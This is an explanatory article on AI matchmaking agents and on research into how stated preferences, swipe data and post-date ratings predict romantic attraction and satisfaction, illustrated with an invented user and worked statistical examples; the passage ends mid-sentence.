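# AI matchmaking agents and the gap between stated partner preferences and eventual satisfaction

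## What an AI matchmaking agent does and which signals it can use

An AI matchmaking agent is software that learns about a person, usually by conversation, and then selects or arranges introductions for them. Start-ups have offered such agents since 2025, and the large dating apps are building their own. Users talk to the program for a while, then wait for it to suggest one person, with some reasons for meeting them. This mostly replaces browsing.

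A matchmaking agent needs some basis for choosing one stranger over another. The obvious one is what the user says she wants, but people's descriptions of an ideal partner only weakly predict their attraction to real people. The agent can also use other kinds of information, and each may lead it to recommend different people.

### One user's path through a service

Ruth, an invented user, is a 34-year-old vet who has just moved to a new city. When she signs up, the agent interviews her by text or voice about her work, her last relationship, whether she wants children and what sort of man she likes. The agent uses a language model, so it can follow up on a vague answer, which a form can't do.

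The service then has to turn the conversation into something a computer can search. Services often store part of it as fixed fields (age, distance, religion, smoker or not) and the rest as a written summary or an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The fields let the service discard everyone Ruth would rule out, and the summary or embedding lets it rank the people who remain. It has to search in both directions, because Ruth must also suit the man it finds for her. Some companies add another step. Ditto, a service for college students, simulates 1,000 possible dates to choose what it claims is the best match, according to Global Dating Insights' *AI-Powered Dating App Ditto Gains Ground on California Campuses*.

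The agent then sends Ruth a short explanation of why it picked this man, usually with photos, and each of them says yes or no. If both say yes, the service may also choose the place and time. After the date, the agent asks Ruth how it went, and her answer can shape the next search. Ditto follows up this way after each date, according to Business Insider's *This startup uses AI to get you on a date*. Without that follow-up, the service would have only what Ruth said before the date, with no information about how she and the man got on in person.

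### Questionnaires, swipes and interviews

Online dating began with forms. Match.com opened in 1995 with searchable personal ads, and eHarmony, from 2000, asked members several hundred questions and sent them people who scored as compatible. Tinder dropped the long form in 2012. Users swiped right on a photo to like someone or left to pass, and could message only people who had liked them back. Hinge, which Justin McLeod founded in 2011, at first matched friends of friends. In 2016 it rejected Tinder's style and relaunched as a "relationship app". "The whole thing was designed around matching you with more and more people," McLeod told Fortune (2016).

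Ten years later, the largest companies have the same complaint. Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, told analysts in August 2026 that her company was moving away from "optimizing for swipe speed and velocity", as Sataua reported in *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (2026). Match Group and Bumble have commercial reasons to say so, since both companies are losing paying users. Match Group, which owns Tinder and Hinge, ended the second quarter of 2026 with 13.3 million, 6% fewer than a year before, although Hinge's rose 17%. Bumble's fell 16.4% to 3.2 million. Liesel Sharabi, who studies dating technology at Arizona State University, told Sataua that with a strong enough algorithm a person could see five profiles and go on a date with one of them.

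The change also affects how much data a service collects about each user. An active swiper can make hundreds of decisions in a week, and the app records them all. An agent that offers one match a week gets at most 52 yes-or-no answers a year from each user, so it has to rely much more on the interview, unless it is part of an app where people also swipe.

### The services in late 2026

Ditto arranges dates by text message. Two Berkeley dropouts, Allen Wang and Eric Liu, launched it in early 2025, and it admits only people with a university or college email address. In February 2026 the student newspaper Daily Nexus described how one student, Leili Shirvani, signed up. She filled in a survey of her likes and dislikes, then exchanged iMessages with a chatbot that writes in lower case, like a student. When Ditto finds a match, it makes a poster that shows the users' photos and explains the pairing,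 and it texts them a place and time to meet. Potential matches arrive on Wednesdays. Shirvani had not yet gone on a date. She doubted that describing what she wanted would find her exactly the right person, and she rather liked that because she thought she was too judgmental. Ditto was still expanding in November 2026, when *A new way to find a match* (Chang, 2026) reported its arrival at the University of Miami.

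The dating app Known has an AI matchmaker that calls the user for an interview of about 30 minutes about jobs, hobbies, past relationships, religious views and ideal partners. The app analyzes hesitations, intonation and laughter as well as the words, as Song reported in *AI Dating App* (2026). The user then uploads photos. If both people accept a match, they can go on a date for a fee of $15. The app sets the time and chooses and books the restaurant, and the two can message each other only from the morning of the date.

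Erica Solberg, a 32-year-old Known user in San Diego, told reporters that she might have swiped left on her first match if she had seen him on Hinge. They had a lot in common, but it ended after one meeting. She talked with her second match for four hours, and they went on a second date. Marie Lansley, a user in San Francisco, waited weeks for a match after an interview of about 15 minutes. The match came with a written summary of why the two might be compatible, but the person was not her type and she was not keen to pay the $15, according to the South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). The interview had impressed her, and in ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) she called its questions "one or two levels deeper" than those of ordinary dating apps. Three matches are far too few to judge Known by, but Lansley's case shows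 that a user can be impressed by the interview and still turn down the match.

Overtone, the best-connected and least visible of the newcomers, began as a project inside Hinge, and McLeod left Hinge to run it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Hinge's founder and CEO is stepping down*, 2025). Match Group kept a stake. The company describes its product as a "voice- and audio-forward matchmaking service" that makes "highly curated introductions", without profiles, a feed or several chats at once. DatingNews (2026) could establish little more than that users will supply audio and video. McLeod justifies the approach by arguing that thousands of people might look like a good match on paper, but compatibility "lives in the nuance". On 18 August 2026 Overtone had a waitlist and $18 million in seed funding but had not launched. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) said it would launch later in the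 year in "select locations".

Bumble is adding an agent to its existing app. Its matchmaker, Bee, talks privately with users to learn their values, goals and communication style, then recommends matches and explains the pairing to both people. Bee will mainly be used in Dates, a section with a small number of curated matches that Bumble announced in March 2026 but has postponed to early 2027. Wolfe Herd has also played down Bee's role, telling analysts that "Bee is not replacing the swipe."

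The sale of Bumble has not changed any of this so far. The investment company Ithaca Holdings agreed on 13 October 2026 to buy Bumble for $1.3 billion, and two of Ithaca's founders, Ravi Gupta and John Hegeman, will become co-chief executives after the takeover, according to KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal*. Bee was still in testing at that point. The deal had not closed by mid-November, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Nov 2026)*, so the new owners will probably make the decisions about Bee's launch.

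Other apps use AI for smaller jobs. Tinder's Chemistry feature suggests profiles that fit a user's interests, and Tinder and Bumble have tools that pick a user's most appealing photos. Wavelength, an Indian app, has an AI voice describe a match before the user sees any pictures.

### What singles say they want from AI

Match Group surveyed about 1,000 single Americans aged 18 to 39 between 13 April and 8 May 2026 and published the results as *AI Is Everywhere. Romance is Still Off-Limits*. While 64% could see AI helping them in dating, 47% had a negative view of AI in romantic contexts. The help they most often had in mind was with improving their profile or keeping a chat alive (27% each), followed by opening a chat (26%) and planning a date (24%). For deeper personal advice, 60% turn to friends, 60% to family and 20% to AI.

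Those four tasks don't include choosing whom to meet, which is a matchmaking agent's main job. Match Group published no figure for it, so its absence doesn't show that singles object to it. The 47% is hard to apply because "romantic contexts" could include dating a chatbot, which respondents disliked by about four to one. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* presented the 64% as the share who say AI helps them with profiles and conversations, but in Match Group's own wording these singles could imagine AI helping. Match Group also sells dating apps and owns part of Overtone, so it has an interest in the finding that people welcome some AI and want humans at the centre.

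Americans in general are more pessimistic. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of US adults said AI will worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships. The question was about society at large, though, so someone could hold that view and still try Known.

### Five signals an agent could serve

Whatever a service collects, it has to treat something as the thing to aim for. There are five main candidates.

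| Signal | What it is | When an agent could have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated preference | What a person says they want in a partner, in a questionnaire, a filter or an interview | Before the first match |
| Behavioural signal | What an app records a person doing, such as swiping, lingering on a profile, messaging or replying | Within days, if the app offers enough to do |
| Post-date rating | A person's report, after meeting someone, of attraction, chemistry or the wish to meet again | The day after a date |
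| Eventual satisfaction | How good a person judges their relationship to be once it is established | Months or years after the introduction |
| Reflective preference | What a person would want after relevant experience, information and thought | Never directly; someone has to infer it |

Suppose five men in Ruth's city would all agree to meet her. In the interview she asks for somebody ambitious and athletic, which fits Colin, a lawyer who runs marathons. But on the swipe app she used last year, she lingered on funny profiles and replied fastest to men without much of a career, which suggests Marco, who plays in a bar band. If she had a drink with each of the five, she would rate Joel highest because he is a wonderful talker. Two years into a relationship, though, she would be happiest with Pete, who is patient and easy to live with, even though she would have given him six out of ten after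 the first date.

Pete doesn't want children, and Ruth told the agent she wasn't sure whether she did. With a few more years of experience and some hard thought, she would find that she wants them enough to accept a slightly less easy relationship, and she would choose Anders. Reflective preference can differ from satisfaction because people care about more than how content they are with a partner. They may also care about children, faith, or living near their parents.

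In real life the five signals will often agree, though this example is built so that they don't. When they disagree, an agent has to follow one or balance them, and it could describe any of the five men as what Ruth wants. The signals an agent can collect early and with little effort are also the easiest to build a product on. It has Ruth's stated preferences within half an hour, but it would learn whether she was satisfied only long after she had stopped using the service, if at all.

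### Speed dating as a research method

Much of the evidence on how these signals relate to each other comes from speed-dating studies. Researchers have single people fill in a questionnaire about what they want in a partner, then bring them together for an event. In the usual heterosexual version, every man meets every woman for a few minutes. After each conversation, both people privately rate the other and say whether they would like to meet again. If both say yes, the researchers pass on their contact details. An event with 12 men and 12 women produces 144 short dates and 288 ratings, and with four-minute dates it takes less than an hour.

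Speed-dating has a big advantage over app data because participants don't choose whom they meet. If Ruth filters for men over six feet, an app will never record how she gets on with a shorter man. At a speed-dating event she meets him anyway, and researchers can compare her rating of him with what she wrote on the questionnaire. From many ratings they can work out her revealed preference, which is the weight she gives a trait when judged by her responses to real people rather than by what she says. If her ratings rise with how funny the men are and don't change with their ambition, humour has a high weight for her and ambition has none, whatever she told the agent. Since everyone meets everyone, researchers can also separate a man's general popularity from Ruth's particular liking for him.

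The main weakness of speed-dating studies is that participants, often students, rate strangers after only a few minutes, so the ratings capture first attraction and little else. Some researchers contact participants again in the following weeks to see who went out together, but few speed dates lead to a relationship, so there is little data on satisfaction.

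## How well stated preferences predict attraction

Ruth told the agent that she wanted somebody ambitious and athletic. This helps the agent choose only if ambition and athleticism increase her liking for a man more than they increase other women's. Psychologists call this preference matching, the idea that people like a partner more when that partner's traits fit their own stated preferences. For decades they assumed it was true. The sociologist Reuben Hill published a survey of what people wanted in a mate in 1945, and in 1989 the psychologist David Buss reported answers from 10,047 people in 37 cultures. But researchers have only checked in the last 25 years or so whether such answers predict how people feel about partners they have met, as Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*.

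Published results conflict so much that there is a study to support almost any position. Much of the conflict comes from which of four tests researchers used. Eastwick and colleagues found 35 published studies relevant to at least one test, but few reported results for more than one. Researchers who relied on the weaker tests were more likely to conclude that preferences matter.

### Four tests of preference matching

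The simplest test is the ideal-trait correlation. Researchers take one trait, say ambition, and ask each person in a sample how much they want it and how ambitious their partner is. If the people who want more ambition also tend to have more ambitious partners, the correlation is positive. (Correlations run from −1 to +1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

This test doesn't measure how much people like their partners, and the correlation can be positive even if preferences have no effect on whom people choose. *Potentials-Attract or Likes-Attract in Human Mate Choice in China* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studied 27,183 users of the dating site Baihe. The best predictor of how much education users asked for was their own education, and partners in the 590 couples in the data, all of whom had met through the site, tended to resemble each other. So a graduate might ask for a graduate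 but end up with one only because she mostly meets graduates. People may also adjust their ideals to fit the partner they have, or see in their partner the traits they hoped to find.

For the raw pattern metric, researchers look at many traits at once. They correlate one person's ideals with her ratings of one partner's traits, and do the same for everyone else in the sample. Then they check whether the people with higher correlations like their partners more. (Before this last step they convert each correlation r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), the Fisher transformation, which spreads out values close to 1 and −1.)

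Suppose Ruth has got to know Joel, the wonderful talker, and rates him on four traits. The numbers are invented.

| | Kind | Attractive | Religious | Quarrelsome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth's ideals | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Average ideals in the sample | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Joel's traits | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Average traits of partners in the sample | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Ruth's ideals average 5.5 and Joel's traits average 5. Subtracting those averages leaves 3.5, 2.5, −1.5 and −4.5 for her and 4, 3, −4 and −3 for him. The products of each pair add up to 41, and the squares add up to 41 for Ruth and 50 for Joel. Dividing the sum of the products by the square root of 41 × 50 gives a correlation of about +0.91, which makes Joel look like an almost perfect match.

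Joel is not a good match for Ruth, because she differs from other people only in wanting a more religious partner, and he is less religious than most. The corrected pattern metric accounts for this. Researchers first subtract the sample average for each trait, which leaves 0, 0, 2 and 0 for Ruth's ideals and 1, 1, −2 and −1 for Joel's traits. They then correlate those numbers as before, which gives −3.5 divided by 4.5, or about −0.78.

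The raw correlation is high because nearly everyone wants a kind, attractive partner who doesn't pick fights, and Joel is one. Researchers can measure this general appeal separately by correlating his traits with the sample's average ideals, which they call normative matching. For Joel it comes to +0.98, so he fits the average person's ideal even better than he fits Ruth's. If Ruth now falls for him, a researcher using the raw metric will count her as evidence that people like partners who match their ideals, and a researcher using the corrected metric will count her as evidence against it. (With only four traits the corrected figure depends almost entirely on religion. Real studies need many more.)

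The level metric goes back to one trait at a time, but this time researchers include how much people like their partners. They fit a regression:

Romantic evaluation = β₀ + β₁ × Ideal + β₂ × Trait + β₃ × (Ideal × Trait) + error

When the ideal and the trait are both measured in standard deviations from the average, β₂ is the trait's effect on liking for someone whose ideal is average, and β₃ is how much that effect grows with each standard deviation increase in the ideal. If β₂ is 0.3 and β₃ is 0.1 for humour, a partner one standard deviation funnier adds 0.4 to the liking of someone who asks for humour one standard deviation more than average, and 0.2 to the liking of someone who asks for it one standard deviation less. If β₃ is zero, people who ask for humour respond to it no more than anyone else. This test is the closest to what an agent does when a user asks for someone ambitious and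 it searches for ambitious men.

### Speed dates

For *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*, Eastwick and Finkel (2008) recruited 163 undergraduates at Northwestern University. One to two weeks before a speed-dating event, the students rated how much looks, earning prospects and qualities such as friendliness mattered in an ideal partner. Each then went on nine to 13 speed dates. For the next month, most of them answered questions every three days about their matches and anyone else who interested them. Their answers covered 143 people whom they knew from ordinary life. The study used 17 measures of romantic interest in all.

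On the questionnaire, men said they cared more than women about looks, and women said they cared more than men about earning prospects, as in earlier surveys. These differences disappeared when the students judged real people, both at the events and outside them. The preferences individual students stated beforehand also failed to predict what inspired their desire at the event.

Eastwick and Finkel suggest that people often don't know why they like someone, so when asked, they answer from a general theory of what is attractive. They took the idea from a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed that people are often wrong about what shaped their judgments, including why they liked a particular pair of stockings. Preferences may also change with mood. A woman chatting calmly with friends can see the benefits of a loyal, reliable man and soon afterwards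 want someone unpredictable and exciting.

Other speed-dating studies also found that stated preferences predicted choices weakly or not at all. In data that Iyengar and colleagues presented in 2005, stated preferences correlated between .00 and .17 with yes-or-no decisions. Todd and colleagues found that stated preferences failed to predict choices, though He and colleagues note that the study had only 46 participants, who talked for five minutes at a time. In a meta-analysis, Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues (2014) found no difference between men and women in how much attractiveness or earning prospects affected their liking for partners. Eastwick did not take this as a refutation of evolutionary psychology. He said that sex differences look very different in the abstract and face to face, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences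 in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013).

The psychologist Norman Li has a different explanation. *A Critical Review of the Literature* (Devenport, Davis-McCabe and Winter, 2023) describes his model, in which people first check that a partner reaches a minimum level on the traits they consider necessities, and only then care about luxuries. If so, a campus speed-dating event is a poor place to detect preferences. Almost every student there has reasonable career prospects, so a woman who insists on a man with some prospects would reject almost nobody for lacking them. In 2013 Li and colleagues ran online chats and speed dates that included people at the low end of status and looks, and found the usual sex differences. ASU News' *Do men and women really look for different things* presented these findings as contradicting the earlier speed-dating studies.

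The two sets of results are compatible if stated preferences mostly help an agent rule people out. That would still be useful, because a dating service's members vary much more than the people at a student event. But those preferences would not help the agent choose among the hundreds of men who meet Ruth's minimum.

### Letting people name their own ideals

The speed-dating researchers had picked the traits themselves, and may have picked the wrong ones. In *Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals*, Sparks, Daly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are especially attracted to partners who have the traits they prefer. If Faye prefers kindness and Sonia prefers ambition, for example, Faye should be especially attracted to kind partners and Sonia to ambitious ones. According to MiNDFOOD, more than 700 people each named their own top three ideals,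 then rated their desire for people they knew, including blind dates, romantic partners and friends.

People liked partners who had the three qualities they had named, but they were just as attracted to people with other good qualities. Eastwick, a co-author, compared this to ordering in a restaurant. In romance, he said, "you might as well let a random stranger order for you" (quoted in PsyBlog's *The Traits People Find Most Attractive In A Partner*).

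This may not be as bad for stated preferences as it sounds. People asked for three ideals tend to give common answers like "funny" or "attractive", and a list that resembles everyone else's can't predict much about one particular person. Ruth's agent would ask about far more than three things, and the worldwide test can show whether a longer list helps.

### The worldwide test

Eastwick and colleagues surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries and 22 languages in 2023. They agreed in advance to report all four tests, and the journal reviewed the plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't choose which test to report after seeing the results. Participants rated how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner, on a scale from 1 to 11, then rated a real person on the same traits. The 5,544 people whom the researchers classed as being in a relationship rated their partner, and the 4,152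 classed as single rated the person they would most like to have a relationship with. Finally, participants answered six questions about their feelings for that person. The resulting score combines desire, such as romantic interest, with closeness, such as whether they would turn to the person first with a problem.

The ideal-trait correlations averaged .33, and all 35 were positive. The raw pattern metric predicted people's feelings fairly strongly, at .37, but the figure fell to .19 with the corrected metric. The level metric averaged .04.

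The result of the raw test comes mostly from shared taste, so on its own it can overstate how well people know what they individually want. Normative matching, the fit between a partner and the average participant's ideals, also predicted people's feelings, at .37. Garth Fletcher developed the theory that people judge partners against their ideals, and his own studies of couples had supported matching. In 2020, he and colleagues recommended that researchers enter normative and individual matching together. When Eastwick and colleagues did so, normative matching kept a coefficient of .34 and individual matching fell to .11. People's own ideals therefore do add something, but about a third as much as shared ideals.

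An agent doesn't need a half-hour interview to learn that a user wants a kind, loyal partner, since most people do. If it ranked candidates by general appeal, it would send all its users to the same few people. An interview can reveal the preferences particular to each user. Wu, Molden and Eastwick (2025), in *Promotion- or Prevention-Focused Self-Evaluation*, still call it a topic of debate whether those preferences robustly predict anything beyond general desirability. Given the size of the worldwide sample, they probably do, but weakly.

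The level metric result means that a stated preference for a single trait is a poor guide to attraction. On average, one standard deviation more of a trait raised people's romantic evaluation by .27 of a standard deviation. The interaction of .04 makes that increase about .31 for someone who wants the trait one standard deviation more than average and about .23 for someone who wants it one standard deviation less than average, so the trait appeals to both nearly equally.

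Eastwick and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,475 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Eastwick and Finkel had 163 students. Each rated about a dozen people, which increased the study's statistical power, but the study was still too small to distinguish a tiny effect from none. Its result rules out a large role for stated preferences and is compatible with the .04.

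The interaction varied between traits. It was between .00 and .02 for considerate, supportive and understanding partners, .07 for ambitious, athletic and extraverted ones, .09 for reserved ones and .13 for religious ones. Ruth's request for someone ambitious and athletic is therefore a better predictor than most. According to the researchers, stated preferences work better for traits that people disagree about. Almost everyone wants a considerate partner, so a test has little variation in the ideal to detect. Religion had the widest spread of answers of all 35 traits, but a more religious partner made almost no difference to liking on average, which suggests that religion attracts some people and puts others off. An interviewer should therefore spend more time on religion and quiet evenings in than on kindness.

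Some of the matching could be wishful, since a woman who is happy with her partner may persuade herself that he is as ambitious as she had hoped. The researchers therefore also tested the partner's level of education, which is harder to reinterpret. The interaction was .06 in the whole sample, slightly above the average for the 35 traits, which suggests that flattering perceptions don't explain all of the matching.

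Culture made less difference than an earlier study had suggested. In 2016, Lam and colleagues found that the corrected metric predicted how people evaluated their relationships in Taiwan (.22) but not in the United States (.05). One possible reason was that Americans find it easier to meet new people and leave a relationship, so they may try out partners who don't fit their ideals. In the worldwide data, individualism, collectivism and people's sense of how easily those around them could meet others had no consistent effect on matching. Most participants had finished secondary school and could probably choose their own partners, so the worldwide study has little bearing on arranged marriage.

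If people's stated preferences are a weak guide, an agent might try to infer their preferences from their reactions. The worldwide test gives some idea of how much this could help. Participants also rated three other people they knew, which let the researchers estimate how heavily each participant weighted each trait. Differences between participants in the weight of a single trait explained about 3% of the variation in romantic evaluations on average, and less than 5% for every trait. The estimates used only four people per participant, and several traits together could explain more. Still, most people seem to respond to most traits in much the same way.

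Stated preferences leave most of attraction unexplained. Earlier research attributed more than half of the variation in romantic evaluations to relationship variance, which is how much one person likes another beyond how much the first tends to like people and how much others tend to like the second. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that matching on all 35 traits may explain 2% to 4% of relationship variance.

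A matchmaking agent would probably do worse than these figures, because the participants already knew the people they were rating. When a woman rates her boyfriend's patience 9 out of 11, she is drawing on years of experience with him. The agent has only his self-description and whatever it can infer from his interview. Thirty of the 35 earlier studies also relied on participants' own ratings of their partners. Eastwick and colleagues expect every effect to shrink when partners rate themselves, and they use .10 as a cautious guess for the corrected metric. Machine-learning researchers have attempted the harder task of predicting attraction from questionnaires that both people fill in before they meet.

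### What people underrate and overrate

Eastwick and colleagues also ranked the 35 traits by average stated importance and compared that ranking with one based on how strongly each trait predicted romantic evaluations of real partners. The second ranking gives the revealed preference of the sample as a whole.

| Trait | Stated rank | Revealed rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A good lover | 12 | 1 |
| Loyal | 1 | 2 |
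| Supportive | 3 | 3 |
| Smells good | 15 | 4 |
| Sexy | 19 | 6 |
| A good listener | 5 | 14 |
| Patient | 10 | 18 |
| Calm, emotionally stable | 12 | 20 |
| Confident | 17 | 26 |
| Religious | 31 | 31 |

The traits people say matter most in a partner are broadly the ones most strongly associated with liking someone. People say loyalty and support matter, for example, and both are associated with liking. But people underrate physical traits and overrate several virtues that sound good in an interview, such as patience and being a good listener.

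Women underrated looks more than men did. Relative to their revealed preferences, women ranked "attractive", "nice body" and "sexy" an average of 13 places too low, and men ranked them about six places too low. Women ranked earning potential about four places too high, while men ranked it about four too low. Revealed preferences were almost identical between the sexes. Attractiveness predicted liking at .46 for heterosexual men and .45 for heterosexual women, and earning potential at .27 and .28. An agent that relied on stereotyped answers would therefore send women richer and less attractive men than they would like best.

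The top of the revealed ranking calls for some caution. People who adore their partners are likely to call them good lovers and to enjoy how they smell, so liking someone probably raises these ratings to some extent. Single participants may also have been guessing how good a lover someone would be. Even if the revealed ranks are right, an agent often can't observe the traits near the top, such as how someone smells, before a date.

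### Ideals that people stated before they met a partner

Defenders of stated preferences can reply that preferences have most of their effect when people choose whom to go out with, a stage that ratings of a partner miss. Daniel Conroy-Beam and David Buss (2016) compared three samples of couples with computer simulations of mate choice and argued that preferences do influence whom people end up with. Their evidence included ideal-trait correlations, which have the weaknesses described above. Data from couples also can't establish whether the ideal or the partner came first.

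The better design is to ask single people for their ideals and follow them until they have partners. Gerlach et al. (2017), in *Predictive Validity and Adjustment of Ideal Partner Preferences*, say little was known about whether ideals guide people's choice of partner because such studies were lacking, and they followed people into new relationships themselves. Campbell, Chin and Stanton (2016) had already reported what they called initial evidence that people form relationships with partners who more closely match their ideals. Both results concern whom people choose, but designers of a matchmaking agent also need to know whether a closer match makes people like the person more.

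Eastwick and colleagues tested this on a separate sample of 1,585 Americans, who stated their ideals and, about three and a half months later, rated a partner or a desired partner. In that time, 189 of the single people had started a relationship. They had stated their ideals beforehand, so they can't have been describing a partner they already had. For them, the corrected metric predicted feelings about the new partner at .24, the same as for the 709 people who had been with one partner throughout. This is good evidence for the defenders, although with 189 people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .10 to .37.

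For the 687 people who were still single, who had also stated their ideals months earlier, the figure was .01. Their ideals did not predict how much they wanted the person they most desired. For single people in the main worldwide sample, who stated their ideals and rated someone in the same sitting, the figure was .19.

Eastwick and colleagues offer two explanations. Rejections during those months may have changed people's ideals. Or single people who are interested in someone may see that person as fitting their ideals only when they have just been thinking about those ideals. If the second explanation is right, some of the .19 in the main sample comes from the order of the questionnaire. It would also be a problem for a matchmaking agent, which typically interviews a single person and introduces someone days or weeks later, when the user may no longer be thinking about their ideals. A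 written summary of why a match suits the user might remind the user of their ideals and make the match seem to fit them, though none of these studies tested this.

When the worldwide team ran the same tests on people in relationships and singles, the corrected metric was similar for both groups, at .17 and .19. This doesn't support the idea that ideals matter more once two people are together, which could have explained the difference between .24 and .01. Eastwick and several co-authors used to believe this idea, partly because studies of couples had found stronger matching than studies of first attraction. But the studies of couples had mostly used the raw pattern metric, while those of first attraction had mostly used the level metric. The follow-up result remains unexplained and needs repeating with more new couples.

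### Age limits, religion and other dealbreakers

Dating apps turn many stated preferences into filters. If Ruth sets a maximum age of 42, the app will never show her a man of 45. Human matchmakers are more flexible. Tawkify, an American company that arranges blind dates for people who want a long-term partner, asks clients for a maximum age, but its matchmakers sometimes go over it when someone seems right in other ways.

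*No gender differences in attraction to young partners* (Eastwick, Finkel and colleagues, 2025) used the company's records. According to UC Davis, these included 9,084 reports from 6,262 people, aged 22 to 85, on about 4,500 blind dates. After each date, both people rated the date, their attraction and their wish for a second date. Men and women were both slightly more attracted to younger partners, although women usually say they want an older man. The correlation was about .10, roughly as much as individual ideals added to general desirability in the worldwide test. Eastwick told Dolan (2025), in *Women also prefer younger romantic partners*, that this is like choosing the younger of two people about 55% of the time.

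The stated age limits made no meaningful difference to attraction. Attraction declined gently with partners' age, with no sudden drop at the limit or steeper decline beyond it. This finding is unusually relevant to matchmaking agents because the daters were paying clients looking for a lasting relationship, and a service knows people's ages in advance.

However, the matchmakers broke the age limits when a person had other advantages, and those advantages could have hidden a small penalty for being too old. Clients who pay a stranger to arrange their dates may also be more open-minded than most people. The study also stopped at the first date, and Eastwick told Dolan that a preference for an older man could start to matter later, before a relationship forms.

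These results give an agent reason to treat an age limit as negotiable if it is a guess about attraction. The agent could ask Ruth why she chose 42. If she thinks she wouldn't fancy an older man, the blind dates suggest that she may well be wrong, and the agent could ask whether to include a few older men. But if she wants children and worries that their father would be 65 when they left school, her limit has nothing to do with attraction. The same is true of a rule against smokers or men who already know they don't want children. Ratings of attraction after a first date can't show that such a rule is mistaken.

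Religion is the only trait here that seems worth taking seriously both for attraction and for how to live. It had the largest interaction in the worldwide test. Among the 189 people in the follow-up study who had found a partner, the interaction was .37, by far the highest for any trait, while among those still single it was −.01. So even religion may have little effect on whom a single person desires, and a good deal more on how they feel about a partner.

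## What swipes and messages show about what people want

Ruth's record on her old swipe app suggests she likes funny men without much of a career, unlike the man she described in her interview. An agent with access to that record could ignore the interview and look for more men like the ones she answered. Match Group favors this approach. AI "is better at inferring what you like, what you dislike", said Bailey, one of its executives, and it takes users less effort than a long questionnaire (MarketBeat, 2026).

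### From a log to a prediction

A dating service can record almost everything its users do. *Matching and Sorting in Online Dating* (Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely, 2010) uses a second-by-second log of whose profile each user opened, whose photos they viewed, whom they wrote to and whom they answered. The log also flagged messages containing a phone number, an email address or a phrase like "let's meet". The profiles that users opened without sending a message are as important as the messages, because they let researchers distinguish the people a user rejected from those the user never saw.

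The simplest way to turn such a log into a prediction is logistic regression. The app gives each profile a score, which is a weighted sum of its features, and converts the score into a probability:

Chance of a like = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Score = b₀ + b₁ × photo + b₂ × bio + b₃ × height + …

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from the average. The constant b₀ sets the chance of a like for an average profile, so a picky user has a lower b₀. A computer finds the weights that make the recorded likes and passes most probable.

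In a swiping experiment described below, the attractiveness of the photo had a weight of 0.80 and the bio had a weight of 0.11. If b₀ is −1.10, an average profile has a 25% chance of a like. A photo one standard deviation better raises that to 43%, and a bio one standard deviation better raises it to 27%. A man whose photo is one standard deviation below average and whose bio is two above has a 16% chance.

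An app that uses one set of weights for everybody ranks people by general appeal. To make the ranking personal, it needs either separate weights for each user or terms that combine features of both people, such as the difference in their ages. Neural networks can learn such combinations without a programmer listing them. The same methods work for messages, where the app predicts a reply instead of a like.

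The company also has to choose what to predict. Tinder's systems used to balance likes, retention and revenue. Since July 2026 their only objective has been "sparks", Tinder's word for conversations that go back and forth at least six times, according to DatingNews (2026). A man who gets many likes but never replies would rank lower under this objective than under a ranking by likes.

The ranking then affects the next round of data. Suppose Ruth would like 30% of the lawyers on the app and 30% of the musicians. She has about a one in three chance of passing on the first three musicians she sees. A simple model would then rank musicians low and show her lawyers, some of whom she would like. Without new data on musicians, the model could not correct its estimate, and after a year her record would look like a strong preference for lawyers. The company can reduce this problem by showing some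 profiles at random, but it would lose some likely matches.

### Whom people write to

Hitsch and colleagues studied 3,004 men and 2,783 women in Boston and San Diego over three and a half months in 2003, excluding people who said they wanted something casual. Men wrote to 12.7% of the profiles they opened and women to 8.2%. Most first messages got no reply (71% of men's and 56% of women's), and only 4.3% of men's and 6.4% of women's led to an exchange of contact details or a phrase about meeting.

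The researchers fitted a logistic model to users' decisions to write to someone, with a separate constant for each user. Looks, which students had rated from the photos, had almost the same weight for men (0.56) as for women (0.58). Women gave income about twice as much weight as men did. This difference matches men's and women's stated preferences better than the speed-dating results do, perhaps because profiles list income, which usually doesn't come up in a four-minute conversation.

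People who exchanged contact details tended to be similar. Their ages correlated at .70, their looks at .31, their incomes at .15 and their years of education at .12. Hitsch and colleagues ran the preferences they had estimated through an algorithm that pairs people so that no man and woman would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. The simulated partners resembled each other in much the same way, so preferences alone can produce a good deal of similarity within couples. But when the researchers used the same method to predict marriages, it produced less similarity in education than real marriages show. This supports the suspicion that graduates marry each other partly because they meet so many other graduates.

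A logistic model of this kind lets a strong feature make up for a weak one, but people don't always choose that way. In 2016 Elizabeth Bruch, Fred Feinberg and Kee Yeun Lee modelled online dating as two decisions, whose profile to open and whom to write to, using more than a million interactions among nearly 2,000 people in New York and New Jersey. Users first screened out anyone with a deal-breaker and then weighed up the rest more carefully, according to the University of Michigan's *First Date?*. Age was a common deal-breaker, especially for younger women, and women looking for men clearly preferred men about six inches taller than themselves. CTV News reported that both sexes were about 20 times less likely to open a profile without a photo.

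If Ruth never opens the profiles of short men, her record doesn't show how she would respond to what else they wrote. An app that treats her passes as a mild dislike of short men would keep showing them to her, while one that treats height as a strict rule would never detect an exception.

*Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, by Bruch and Newman (2018), deals with how high people aim. The data were a month of messages between heterosexual users of a dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle in January 2014. To rank users by desirability, Bruch and Newman used PageRank, an algorithm invented for ranking web pages:

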